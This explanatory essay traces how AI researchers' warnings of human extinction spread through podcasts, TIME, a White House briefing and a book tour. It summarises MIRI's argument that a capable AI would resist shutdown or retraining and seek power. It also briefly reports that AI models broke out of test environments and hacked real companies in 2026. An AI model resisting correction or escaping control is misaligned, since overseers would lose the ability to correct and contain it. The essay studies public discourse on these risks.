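# How AI researchers' statements of doom spread through the media, and how the public reacted

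## Terms, people and kinds of evidence

Since 2022 some of the people who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) have said in public that it may kill everyone, and a few have added that they see little hope of preventing this. For years such warnings circulated mainly among specialists and on a few internet forums. Podcasts, short video clips, magazine essays and a book tour now also carry them to a lay audience, meaning people who neither work on AI nor belong to the communities that debate its risks. In September 2026 a resignation post on the social platform X drew more than 100 million views. Journalists, therapists and pollsters have recorded how people reacted, but it is harder to establish whether the warnings caused those reactions.

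A *doom statement* is any public statement by an AI researcher that AI will, or may well, kill or permanently disempower humanity. *AI anxiety* is fear or distress about any of AI's effects, from job loss to extinction. It is not a psychiatric diagnosis.

### The argument and the people who make it

Four people come up repeatedly. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and has tried for more than twenty years to make the AI industry take the danger seriously. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* (International Business Times) described Jacob Coxon as a 27-year-old Cambridge-trained mathematician. He spent three years making models more capable, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic, the maker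 of Claude, and resigned in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment science work at the time, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed in his job, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

*The Problem*, published by MIRI, gives a full version of the argument behind most of their statements. Companies are trying to build *superintelligence*, AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every mental task. Progress need not stop at the human level, because transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons, and engineers can add computing power to a machine far more easily than evolution could enlarge the human brain. Engineers create such a system by running a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they cannot read from those numbers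 what goals it will pursue. *Alignment*, making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity intend, therefore remains unsolved for anything much smarter than its makers. A system that competently pursues almost any goal will treat shutdown or retraining as an obstacle and find power and resources useful. Companies correct today's models by trial and error, but an error with a superintelligence could leave nobody able to correct it, so its makers would have to get alignment right the first time.

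The links in this chain are disputed. Kraus (2025) reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He left open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity, and what would happen before anyone built one. The book compares training with natural selection, which gave humans a taste for junk food instead of a wish to maximise their offspring. Kraus objected that evolution had no engineer who could pause the process, run tests and change course. He also thought that weaker AI systems might help to align stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that methods tested on systems too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first one strong enough to do so. Much of the disagreement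 is about whether there is a sharp break between the systems people can safely study and those strong enough to kill everyone.

Kraus expected that visible accidents would happen before superintelligence and might push governments to act. Events in the summer of 2026 partly supported this. OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems. Coxon described the attack on Hugging Face, an AI company, as a warning shot that had made it more feasible for American companies to agree to slow down.

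### Probability, prediction and hopelessness

A researcher who makes a doom statement may be giving odds, forecasting an outcome, or saying that the outcome can no longer be avoided. Lay audiences often hear all three as the same message.

In a reply to Coxon, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hindustan Times reproduced the reply in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* Researchers call such a figure a *p(doom)*, meaning a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Hubinger added that he thought the risk from current models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. The estimate was his alone, and Financial Express noted in *‘AI could kill all humans’* that Anthropic had assigned no such probability.

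In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in TIME about building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, and concluded: "If we actually do this, we are all going to die." This is a conditional prediction, and a listener who drops the "if" changes the claim. The book's title keeps the condition. So does *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the book's website, which also calls for an international treaty and notes that countries have backed away from very large nuclear warheads and some biological weapons before. People who ask for a treaty on those grounds have not concluded that disaster is inevitable.

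A *statement of hopelessness* is a doom statement that adds that the speaker sees little or no chance of preventing the outcome. The best-known example is Yudkowsky's post of 1 April 2022, which he presented as an April Fool's joke. In it he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" and called survival "unattainable". A year later, clarifying his TIME article, he wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposals and added, "I expect that we all die." He still thought a coalition of nuclear powers could choose otherwise. Hopelessness in this sense does not mean giving up. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, the podcast host Ryan Sean Adams quoted a MIRI director to him: "We've given up hope, but not the fight."

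Coxon's resignation post is easy to misclassify. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, so the post is a doom statement, though it mostly reports what other people think. He also wrote that he was optimistic about the potential for coordination, although he doubted that the companies were on track to prevent a global race.

News reports also blur these distinctions. Eastern Eye, in *Why are companies unable to do anything*, referred to Hubinger's "prediction" that AI could kill all humans, two sentences before giving the figure of more than 10%. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, suggested that the number itself is misunderstood because 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while hardly anyone outside would board an aircraft with those odds. The comparison is fair about how much risk people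 accept, but less fair about where the number comes from. Engineers can estimate the risk of a flight from a long record of flights, and no such record exists for superintelligence.

Different people's figures are also hard to compare because they answer different questions. MIRI quotes two very different figures from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk. Axios reported an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Nolan reported the results of a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts.

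| Who | Estimate | Of what | Time limit or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade |
| Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | within 20 years |
| Hinton, April 2024 | more than 50% | "the existential threat" | none stated |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated |
| MIRI's research leadership | more than 90% | human extinction | if governments do not respond soon and aggressively |
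| Machine-learning researchers, typical answer, 2022 | 5% | extinction or a similarly severe outcome | none stated |

### How a statement travels

Most of what the public hears from AI researchers reaches them through other people. *Amplification* is the process by which hosts, editors, platforms and other speakers carry a statement to people its author would not have reached. Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, amplified Coxon's warning by endorsing it, and Axios judged that the warning then became far more explosive. Coxon's appearance with Anderson Cooper on CNN carried it further. The wording of a statement explains only part of its reach. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that Jan Leike's very similar post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, a small fraction of Coxon's total.

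*Framing* is the choice of headline, image, excerpt, comparison and context that shapes how an audience interprets a statement. Hubinger's reply was only a few sentences long, but an editor could quote it accurately and lead with the probability, the admission that Anthropic had no plan to align a superintelligence, or his view that present models pose little danger. Many commentators framed the reply as a public-relations blunder or as a way of advertising Anthropic's power shortly before it sold shares to the public.

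*Agenda-setting* is a different effect, in which media attention influences which issues people think matter. It depends on the quantity and prominence of coverage, not on whether anyone is persuaded. A viewer who finds every doom statement absurd may still come to rank AI among the country's main problems because it leads the news each evening. Researchers look for the effect by comparing the volume of coverage of an issue with the share of people who name that issue as important. This comparison is hard to interpret because editors also follow their audiences. By the spring of 2026, according to the polls that Lichtenberg collected, American opinion had turned against new data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Newsrooms that gave Coxon so much space that September were serving a public already uneasy about AI.

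### What each kind of evidence can answer

Documents show what a speaker said, and view counts give a rough idea of how far it spread. After the TIME article, critics accused Yudkowsky of proposing nuclear strikes. Anyone can check this against the text, in which he asked governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and to run some risk of a nuclear exchange. View counts are less precise. Axios reported over 110 million views of Coxon's post, while Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote for the Associated Press that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people. These figures aren't equivalent, because one person can produce several views. View counts also don't measure whether people believed what they saw, and somebody who scrolls past in a second may count for as much as somebody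 who reads to the end.

Researchers use content analysis to measure what the media published or broadcast, and how often. They collect articles or broadcasts by a fixed rule and define categories, such as whether the headline mentions extinction or whether the article quotes a critic. Two or more people sort the same items independently, and the researchers check how often these coders agree, then count the items in each category. The results depend on the search terms and the outlets sampled, and they do not show whether the coverage alarmed anyone.

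Forum threads and comment sections show people's reactions in their own words, sometimes with more candour than they would show an interviewer. They do not show how common each reaction is, because commenters select themselves, moderators remove some posts, and voting and ranking systems push others to the top. If nine in ten comments under a video express despair, most viewers may have despaired, or most may have felt little and left without commenting.

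Therapists and reporters describe fewer cases in much more depth, so they can show what this distress looks like in a particular life. One well-documented case is enough to prove that something happens, but these cases are weak evidence of how often it happens, because therapists meet people who seek help and reporters look for people with a story to tell. The evidence linking the distress to a doom statement is usually the patient's or interviewee's own account of why they feel as they do.

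A poll can estimate how many people hold a view if its sample resembles the population, but the wording of the question can change the answer considerably. In the AI Impacts survey, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question named human loss of control over advanced AI, although losing control is only one route to such an outcome. Wording may affect the public even more than these specialists, because many people have never considered the matter before the interviewer asks. A pollster who repeats the same question can detect a change between two dates, but has only the timing as evidence of what caused it.

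Experiments test cause directly. A researcher randomly assigns people to read a doom statement or some other text, then asks both groups the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups differ on average only in what they read, so a gap between their answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the reading. But the setting is artificial. Participants usually see one short text, often for payment, and answer within minutes, whereas outside the experiment a person might see the same message forty times in a month, from friends as well as strangers.

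### A distressed post after a viral clip

Suppose a clip of a researcher predicting extinction spreads widely, and in the following days hundreds of people write online that they cannot sleep for fear of AI. It is natural to blame the clip. But some of them would have written that anyway. If a million people watch it, and in any ordinary week two in every thousand such people post something about their dread of AI, then two thousand distressed posts will follow the clip even if it upset nobody. The effect of the clip is the difference between two shares:

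effect = (share of viewers in distress after watching) − (share of the same viewers who would have been in distress without it)

Nobody can observe the second share, because the same people cannot both watch and not watch. An experimenter can estimate it from the group that read something else, but someone who only collects posts has no such group to estimate it from.

Other events also make it hard to tell what people were reacting to. Coxon's post appeared weeks after the news that AI agents had hacked into real companies, and Fortune (2026) suggested that this incident, together with worry about data centres and jobs, had made the public more receptive to him. Someone who posted in fear that week may have been reacting to any of these. People who are already anxious about AI also search for material on it, and recommendation systems then show them more, so their distress may predate the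 clip they saw.

A post that names the clip is better evidence that the clip caused the writer's fear than a post that merely came after it, because the writer knows when the fear began and may be right about its source. But people tend to explain a mood by the most vivid thing that happened near it, and someone who has been uneasy for months may write "this video broke me" about the video that put that unease into words. Even so, the clip may have frightened people who were already unsettled by the hacking news and would have coped with either one alone. For them, it makes little sense to ask which of the two was the cause.

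## Podcasts and the TIME article, 2022 to 2023

In April 2022, Yudkowsky was writing for forum readers who had followed his argument for years. By April 2023, a Fox News correspondent had read some of his words aloud at a White House briefing, and the room had laughed. During that year, two podcast hosts who normally cover cryptocurrency, the editors of TIME, the correspondent, and the journalists who reported on the briefing each chose parts of what he had said and passed them on.

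### The "death with dignity" post

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, a discussion forum he had founded. He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The previous November, he had told other researchers that preparing for a lucky surprise probably looked like trying to "die with more dignity".

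Campaigners for assisted dying use "death with dignity" to mean ending a life on one's own terms when no cure is left. A reader who brings that meaning to the post will take it as advice to stop struggling. Further down, though, Yudkowsky gave the word a technical meaning. He measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival, so that each extra unit, or bit, of dignity doubles the odds:

dignity gained (in bits) = log₂(odds of survival after) − log₂(odds of survival before)

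The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%. The smaller improvement looks worthless on a percentage scale, but Yudkowsky wanted to give people a reason to work for it. He joked that a project might double humanity's chances "from 0% to 0%" and still count. When an imagined reader asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle, Yudkowsky answers, "Don't be ridiculous." Someone who followed the post would keep trying to prevent extinction.

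Several of the post's questions concern how people will react. He told readers that a private breakdown was acceptable but that they should not go wailing through the streets, because others would then associate the belief with people who cannot control themselves. He ruled out lying to keep everyone cheerful. He also ruled out desperate schemes that break ordinary ethics, saying they would not save the world anyway. Asked whether plain talk might drive some people to desperation, he replied that he had tried for a while not to panic anyone and it hadn't particularly worked. He thought survival slightly more likely if people could discuss the danger openly, even though some of them might then do unhelpful things.

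The last question in Yudkowsky's post is whether it is all an April Fool's joke. He answers "Why, of course!" but also calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters get desperate enough. When the imagined reader asks again, he replies that only they can decide which mental world to live in. He adds that plenty of serious people will say artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, is thirty years away, and that readers who find this persuasive will be happier believing it. He had introduced this exchange as an easy line of retreat, and the April Fool's date let readers who could not bear the message dismiss it.

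The post drew more than 500 comments. Some readers asked again whether it was a joke, although he had apparently just answered that. One asked, "completely seriously", how forum members could help with MIRI's new strategy, and others wondered whether MIRI still had a strategy. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, another forum member granted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that the right aim was to maximise the log odds of survival, but objected that the slogan was demotivating and depressing. In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still rescue a losing hand, and the advice was to play as if one of them would come. The two writers recommended the same work but disagreed about the frame of mind in which people would do it best.

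A colleague at MIRI explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares approved, that only the title and the answer about April Fools' Day were jokes and the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view. Not all of the staff shared that view. In a survey a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had estimated the danger at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require anyone to think in terms of dignity.

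This reading fits the text well, but it was in a comment thread, while the title, worded like a press release, appeared wherever people linked to the post. Readers who wanted reassurance could point to the date, though everything else in the post supported the worst interpretation.

### Two hosts and an existential crisis

Ten months later, Yudkowsky reached a different audience through Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency. Its hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, wanted an episode on AI because ChatGPT, released less than three months earlier, had excited their listeners. Yudkowsky told them he had time for podcasts because he was on sabbatical, feeling burned out after twenty years of working on the problem. The hosts released the interview on 20 February 2023.

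The hosts of Bankless chose the title *We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). On the episode page, they wrote that the conversation had sent them "into an existential crisis" and that its main claim was that humanity is on the cusp of developing AI that will destroy it. They warned listeners that there was "no going back" once they dived in. A link to buy or claim the episode as a digital collectible appears above the warning, and an invitation to subscribe and links to a cryptocurrency exchange and other sponsors appear below it.

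The hosts also chose to open the episode with a clip of Yudkowsky saying that he hears "the last winds start to blow, the fabric of reality start to fray". In the full conversation, this comes shortly after Adams asks how worried people should be about ChatGPT itself and Yudkowsky answers, "Zero." He then says he hopes that the technology will stall and a ten-year lull in AI will follow, but admits that he doesn't predict it. The clip starts after this, at his prediction, though it includes the next sentence, in which he says that this thing alone cannot end the world.

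After the clip Adams added his own warning: "don't listen to this episode if you're not ready for an existential crisis". He said the recording had left him shaken, and that he wanted to refute Yudkowsky but didn't know enough to do it. He said he was grateful for Yudkowsky's honesty, as a patient might be grateful to a doctor for saying that an illness is terminal. He told Hoffman he expected to need their debrief that evening, "and maybe have you give me some counseling", he added, laughing. Hoffman offered to play psychologist.

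Hoffman was surprised that the conversation had hit Adams so hard. He said he tended to think "whatever" and go about his life. So before any poll or experiment, there was a record of two lay listeners reacting quite differently to the same conversation. Adams had a commercial reason to play up his reaction, since a shaken host makes people curious. But he also told listeners that he and Hoffman had been caught flat-footed and could have done a better job as interviewers, which suggests he wasn't only promoting the episode.

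Near the end, Adams returned to the comparison with a terminal diagnosis and asked, "Okay, doc, how long do we have?" Yudkowsky said he had no idea. It could be three years or fifteen, but he did not really see fifty without some giant catastrophe first. In the show notes, this became "on the cusp". Adams then asked for other experts to consult. Yudkowsky named the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as the main person with a coherent technical view opposed to his own, and also suggested the economist Robin Hanson. He had already said, when asked, that his view was not the consensus.

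He gave mixed answers about hope. He saw no hopeful outcome that fitted his model of the problem, and when Adams asked what a good outcome would look like, he answered that it would look like him being wrong. But he also said that he would keep fighting until the end, "which I wouldn't do if I had literally zero hope". He expected the interview to do more harm than good, mainly by attracting people with clever schemes that would not work, and treated going on the show as an experiment.

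The hosts had planned to end with cryptocurrency but dropped most of that part because it felt pointless. They kept the legal notice their lawyers require, in which Adams reminds listeners that crypto is risky and they could lose everything. Hoffman said, "Apparently not as risky as AI, though."

The next day the two hosts released Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023), a half-hour conversation between them of the kind that normally goes only to paying subscribers. They explained that the fate of humanity might depend on it. Yudkowsky returned to answer listeners' questions, which were mostly about his argument. One listener asked how an AI without a body could act in the physical world, and another asked why it would not leave Earth and ignore us. Yudkowsky said that an AI would spare people if it cared about them even slightly, but that making it care slightly is as hard as making it care completely.

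Volunteers from the forums transcribed the interview. Their first version had serious errors, and a corrected transcript followed two weeks after the broadcast. Anyone can check what was said, but the size of the audience is harder to establish. Podcast apps do not publish download numbers, and YouTube's view count combines people who listened in February 2023 with everyone who has found the video since.

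### The TIME article

TIME then gave Yudkowsky a larger audience, with no particular interest in technology. On 29 March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky had refused to sign, and TIME published his reasons the same day under the headline "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down".

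He argued that a six-month pause would do very little, partly because of how long safety work might take. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily require a separate effort half as long, about thirty years.

In the TIME article he asked for the following:

- an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries;
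- the closure of all large GPU clusters, the halls of specialised chips on which companies train AI;
- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, which governments would lower as training methods became more efficient;
- a register of every such chip sold;
- a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

He would have liked to spare AI trained only on problems in biology, and offered to drop even this exception if it complicated matters.

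About halfway through the article, Yudkowsky quoted an email from his partner, with her permission. Her daughter Nina had lost a tooth on the same day that she saw GPT-4 "blow away" a series of standardised tests. She wrote that it was all going too fast, and that she worried about adding to his grief but would rather he knew hers. Yudkowsky commented that once insiders are grieving because a child may not get to grow up, nobody should be playing political chess over a six-month pause. After his list of demands, he wrote that if governments adopted them, he and his partner would hold each other and say that a miracle had happened.

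This may be the most effective passage in the essay for lay readers, because it needs no technical background. The grief it describes is also evidence, which the argument doesn't provide, that Yudkowsky and his partner believe what he says. That answers readers who suspect a publicity stunt, though it has no bearing on whether the two are right.

In Yudkowsky's account of how everyone would die, an AI emails instructions to laboratories, has them make proteins to order and builds its own artificial life forms from there. He mentions nuclear weapons only near the end, as a risk that governments should accept when enforcing the ban.

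Within hours, other outlets chose their own sentences to quote. Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, posted an extract under the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down* (2023) and ended it at "we are all going to die". Business Insider led with the demand to "shut it all down" and called the piece alarming. Neither quotation distorts the article, since Yudkowsky ended a paragraph of short, blunt sentences with the first and repeated the second throughout.

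### The question at the White House

At a White House press briefing on 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News began by citing the open letter, which he attributed to a thousand of the world's smartest people, and asked whether the government would regulate AI (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). Jean-Pierre referred him to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the administration had issued the previous October, and to a "comprehensive process".

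Doocy then said that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believed that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause on AI development. He asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The official transcript marks laughter here. Jean-Pierre also laughed and complimented his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked, and she repeated that there was a comprehensive process.

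Yudkowsky had written that everyone's death was the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current circumstances. Doocy left out both "most likely" and the condition that the AI be superhuman, which suggested that ordinary AI development, of the kind that had produced ChatGPT, would kill everyone unless somebody paused it. He then asked whether the president worried that AI could become self-aware, although Yudkowsky had stated in the article that the danger doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. That question made the warning sound more like a film plot than a concern about a research programme, and so easier for a White House official to laugh off.

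It is impossible to tell from the journalists' laughter how they took the claim, since they may have laughed out of disbelief, nerves or appreciation of Doocy's timing. The coverage more clearly presented the exchange as a funny moment at the White House, with extinction as the punchline. Asher (2023), *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, reported it for the Independent under a headline that began with the press secretary's laugh and ended with Yudkowsky's phrase. Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* was a comic item about a "Robot Apocalypse", and it misdated the Thursday briefing to Friday.

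The exception came from Doocy's own employer, Fox News. Its article *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quoted Yudkowsky's sentence in full, including its references to superhuman AI and current circumstances, and explained that he wanted a moratorium far broader than the one in the open letter. The format accounts for some of what Doocy's question left out, since a reporter in a crowded briefing has only a few seconds to speak and a writer has as many lines as the story needs.

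### Did he call for violence?

People in the briefing room laughed at the extinction claim, while critics on Twitter objected to the paragraph on enforcement. They said Yudkowsky was calling for violence, and some said he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign a treaty. He replied on 30 and 31 March.

He replied to the charge of violence that every law rests on force. People who defy a law go to jail, and the police may shoot those who try to escape. An effective treaty may likewise mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He said George Orwell and the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein had taught him to state such consequences openly, and complained that his critics were punishing him for doing so. Opponents could argue that the treaty did not justify the force it required, he said, but in ordinary speech "violence" means unlawful force, and people who say they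 oppose violence do not mean that they oppose police officers. He thought that confusing lawful with unlawful force might even encourage actual terrorism.

After the article was published, Yudkowsky clarified that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first and still supported the taboo against doing so. He meant that a coalition should be willing to bomb a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if the country that owned it had nuclear arms and threatened to retaliate. He argued that saying so well in advance would make a strike less likely to be necessary, because the other government would not gamble on the coalition backing down. He believed that a lack of such clarity had helped to start both world wars.

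He is right that the article did not call for first use of nuclear weapons. The broader charge that he called for violence is harder to dismiss, and his second reply weakens his first. On 31 March he granted that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to declare its intent to strike a non-signatory. A country that never signed has broken no law it agreed to, so the comparison with police officers and convicted criminals does not cover strikes on non-signatories, the case that mattered most. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

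Whether such a strike could be justified depends mainly on how likely one thinks extinction is. If bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country carried a one-in-ten chance of starting a war that killed half of humanity, the expected loss would be 5% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the strike would make sense only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than five percentage points. Yudkowsky, who considered extinction nearly certain otherwise, could easily expect a reduction that large. Someone who puts the entire risk from AI at 5% could not, because destroying one building would not remove all of it. Counting future generations as well would make a smaller reduction sufficient, but would not remove the disagreement.

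These clarifications did not spread well. Yudkowsky posted them on Twitter, and the essay on TIME's website did not include them. Somebody later added them to a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by careful calculation. Many of them already knew his views.

### Fridman and Patel

Two long interviews came out around the same time as the TIME article. In one, Lex Fridman, a computer scientist who hosts one of the most popular interview podcasts, spoke with Yudkowsky for more than three hours. The episode was subtitled "Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization".

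Towards the end, Fridman asked for advice to young people. Yudkowsky's answer, "Don't expect it to be a long life," became the best-known line of the interview. According to a machine-generated summary by TwinMind, he also told them not to put their happiness into the far future, and to be ready to help in case he turned out to be wrong. In the same part of the interview, he said he had grown up on transhumanist books, whose writers hope that technology will end ageing, and had never expected to die after eighty years. He said he would rather go down fighting than give up.

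The first sentence of that answer works well as a clip because it lasts about two seconds, is easy to understand, and addresses the viewer directly, while most doom statements are about humanity as a whole. The advice to be ready comes afterwards, so a teenager who sees only the opening hears a prediction of their own death without hearing what to do about it.

Dwarkesh Patel, a younger interviewer whose podcast was popular with people in the AI industry, spent the first nine minutes of his interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the TIME article. His description of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, begins by saying that he had spent four hours trying to find reasons why AI might not kill everyone, and that Yudkowsky had explained why he was wrong. Two paragraphs later, he directed listeners to more than an hour of the episode in which the two debate "the main reasons I still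 think doom is unlikely". People who read only the opening line would have thought Yudkowsky had persuaded him.

Patel came with counterarguments and pressed them for an hour, whereas Adams had wanted to object but didn't know how. The difference probably mattered, because Adams's listeners heard a frightening argument with little resistance, while Patel's heard the same doom statement and also saw that an intelligent person can hear all of it and remain unpersuaded.

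### Which sentences travelled

The phrases that spread furthest in these months were short, contained no technical words and made sense on their own: "Literally everyone on Earth will die", "shut it all down", "we are all going to die" and "don't expect it to be a long life". Yudkowsky wrote or spoke all of them, so the people who spread them did not have to invent anything. He had said in 2022 that he preferred plain speech to keeping people calm.

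Whether a qualification was repeated seems to have depended on where it appeared. The Slashdot extract keeps "If we actually do this" because the condition is part of the sentence, so an editor who cuts at full stops will keep it. Qualifications in neighbouring sentences were easier to lose. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that humanity could in principle survive creating something much smarter than itself, given precision, preparation and new scientific insights. He also described "a tiny flash of hope" on hearing that people outside the industry, when they first learned of the danger, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build the thing. Doocy used neither passage, and neither fits the story of a man who predicts the end of the world. The remarks on first use of nuclear weapons were the least likely to be repeated, because they came two days later and in another place.

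Selective quotation sometimes made the message less frightening. Doocy left out the airstrikes, which would have made his question more alarming and less funny, while critics on Twitter quoted the airstrikes and mostly ignored the lost tooth. Bankless emphasized the dread, and Mediaite presented the exchange as a joke. They each chose what suited their audience, so one listener might know Yudkowsky as a grieving man who predicted doom and another as the man who wanted to bomb data centres. These are only a few well-documented cases, which people remember because they spread, and a careful paraphrase that reached nobody would have left little trace.

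Any one speaker's influence became difficult to trace after that spring. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May, and reporters could then quote a far more eminent scientist on the same danger.

The reception may also have affected the people who made the statements. In February 2023, Yudkowsky told Bankless that anybody hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem, and he doubted that educating the public would help much. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that broad public communication and policy change were now its top priority. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

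## The book tour for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In 2023, other people chose which of Yudkowsky's sentences to repeat. MIRI made public communication one of its top priorities in 2024, and its staff then chose a sentence themselves as the title of a book. In May 2025, Soares told forum readers in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that it would be about 60,000 words long, written for a broad audience and released by a professional publisher. MIRI planned a publicity campaign for the September release, with a publicist, advertising, advance praise and a long run of interviews.

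### Making a bestseller

The preparation took about 18 months, mostly out of public view, according to MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025). In the summer of 2025, the staff invited supporters to design advertisements. MIRI's call for entries, *IABIED* (2025), offered $1,000 for a design they could use on a San Francisco billboard and another $1,000 for one they could use in the subways of Washington or New York. The staff also prepared advertisements for the website of the news outlet Semafor, which interviewed both authors at the launch. Semafor wrote in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that the authors "leave no room for nuance or compromise".

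MIRI gathered endorsements months ahead from people whom very different audiences would trust, including the actor Stephen Fry, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Some endorsers did not accept the book's conclusion. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he doubted the current path would lead to extinction, and MIRI printed this. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, called the book "a thought-provoking scenario" and added that exploring such possibilities raises questions too important to overlook. MIRI published both sentences on release day, but its *Media Kit*, which journalists use for quotations, has only the second, so a reporter relying on it would not know that Bengio had called the book a scenario.

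Pre-orders count together with first-week sales towards a place on the bestseller lists. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) invited people who pre-ordered to two online question-and-answer events, one of them with the popular blogger Tim Urban. On release day, MIRI asked supporters to buy a few copies as Christmas presents. The book reached number 7 on The New York Times's combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number 8 on its hardcover nonfiction list. Supporters celebrated on LessWrong in *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, where one person asked what the ranking meant, given that the book had few reviews on Amazon.

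A bestseller list ranks a book against whatever else sold that week, so an organised group can raise a book's placing by buying copies in the same week. MIRI announced the placings without saying how many copies had sold, and its March newsletter told supporters that the book might never have made the list without their help (MIRI, 2026). The book's inclusion among the best books of 2025 in The New Yorker and The Guardian is better evidence of its reception outside the movement, because supporters could not secure it by buying copies.

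MIRI (2025) reported in December that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it brought in, though critics often suspect people who make doom statements of profiting from fear. Yudkowsky and Soares had said beforehand that they did not expect to earn anything from it. But MIRI used the same report to make its first appeal to donors in six years, citing the book as the main evidence that it deserved support. The appeal raised just over $1.8 million, well short of what MIRI had hoped for.

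### What interviewers asked

Kevin Roose profiled Yudkowsky for The New York Times just before the book's publication, in an article that DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*. Most of the questions Roose reported asking were about the argument and the policy. When he asked whether researchers had made progress in reading the inner workings of AI models, Yudkowsky compared this to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs. When Roose asked whether a shutdown would delay cures for diseases, Yudkowsky granted that the benefits were real but said they were not worth exterminating all life on Earth.

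Roose's profile also included many personal details about Yudkowsky. He had trimmed his beard for the tour and replaced a golden top hat with a muted newsboy cap, "a result of observer feedback". He had withdrawn an erotic fantasy novel from Amazon after a fan suggested it might put readers off. He had at first resisted the profile because he thinks people should care about ideas and not personalities, but he agreed partly because he hoped to win others to the cause.

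Roose also told readers that "death with dignity" had meant helping people accept their fate instead of fighting a losing battle. Yudkowsky had rejected this reading in the 2022 post. Three years later, Roose, who had met with him several times, presented it to a far larger audience than the post had reached.

NPR's Martin Kaste covered the subject in a short radio segment, *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*. After Soares said the book's title, Kaste told listeners, "Let that sink in and look around you," and asked whether everything around them would really go away in a few years. Soares said he could not say when, but it might be a couple of years or a dozen. Kaste then gave the critics' view that current training methods cannot produce even human-level intelligence, and that the doomers are unwittingly advertising the technology.

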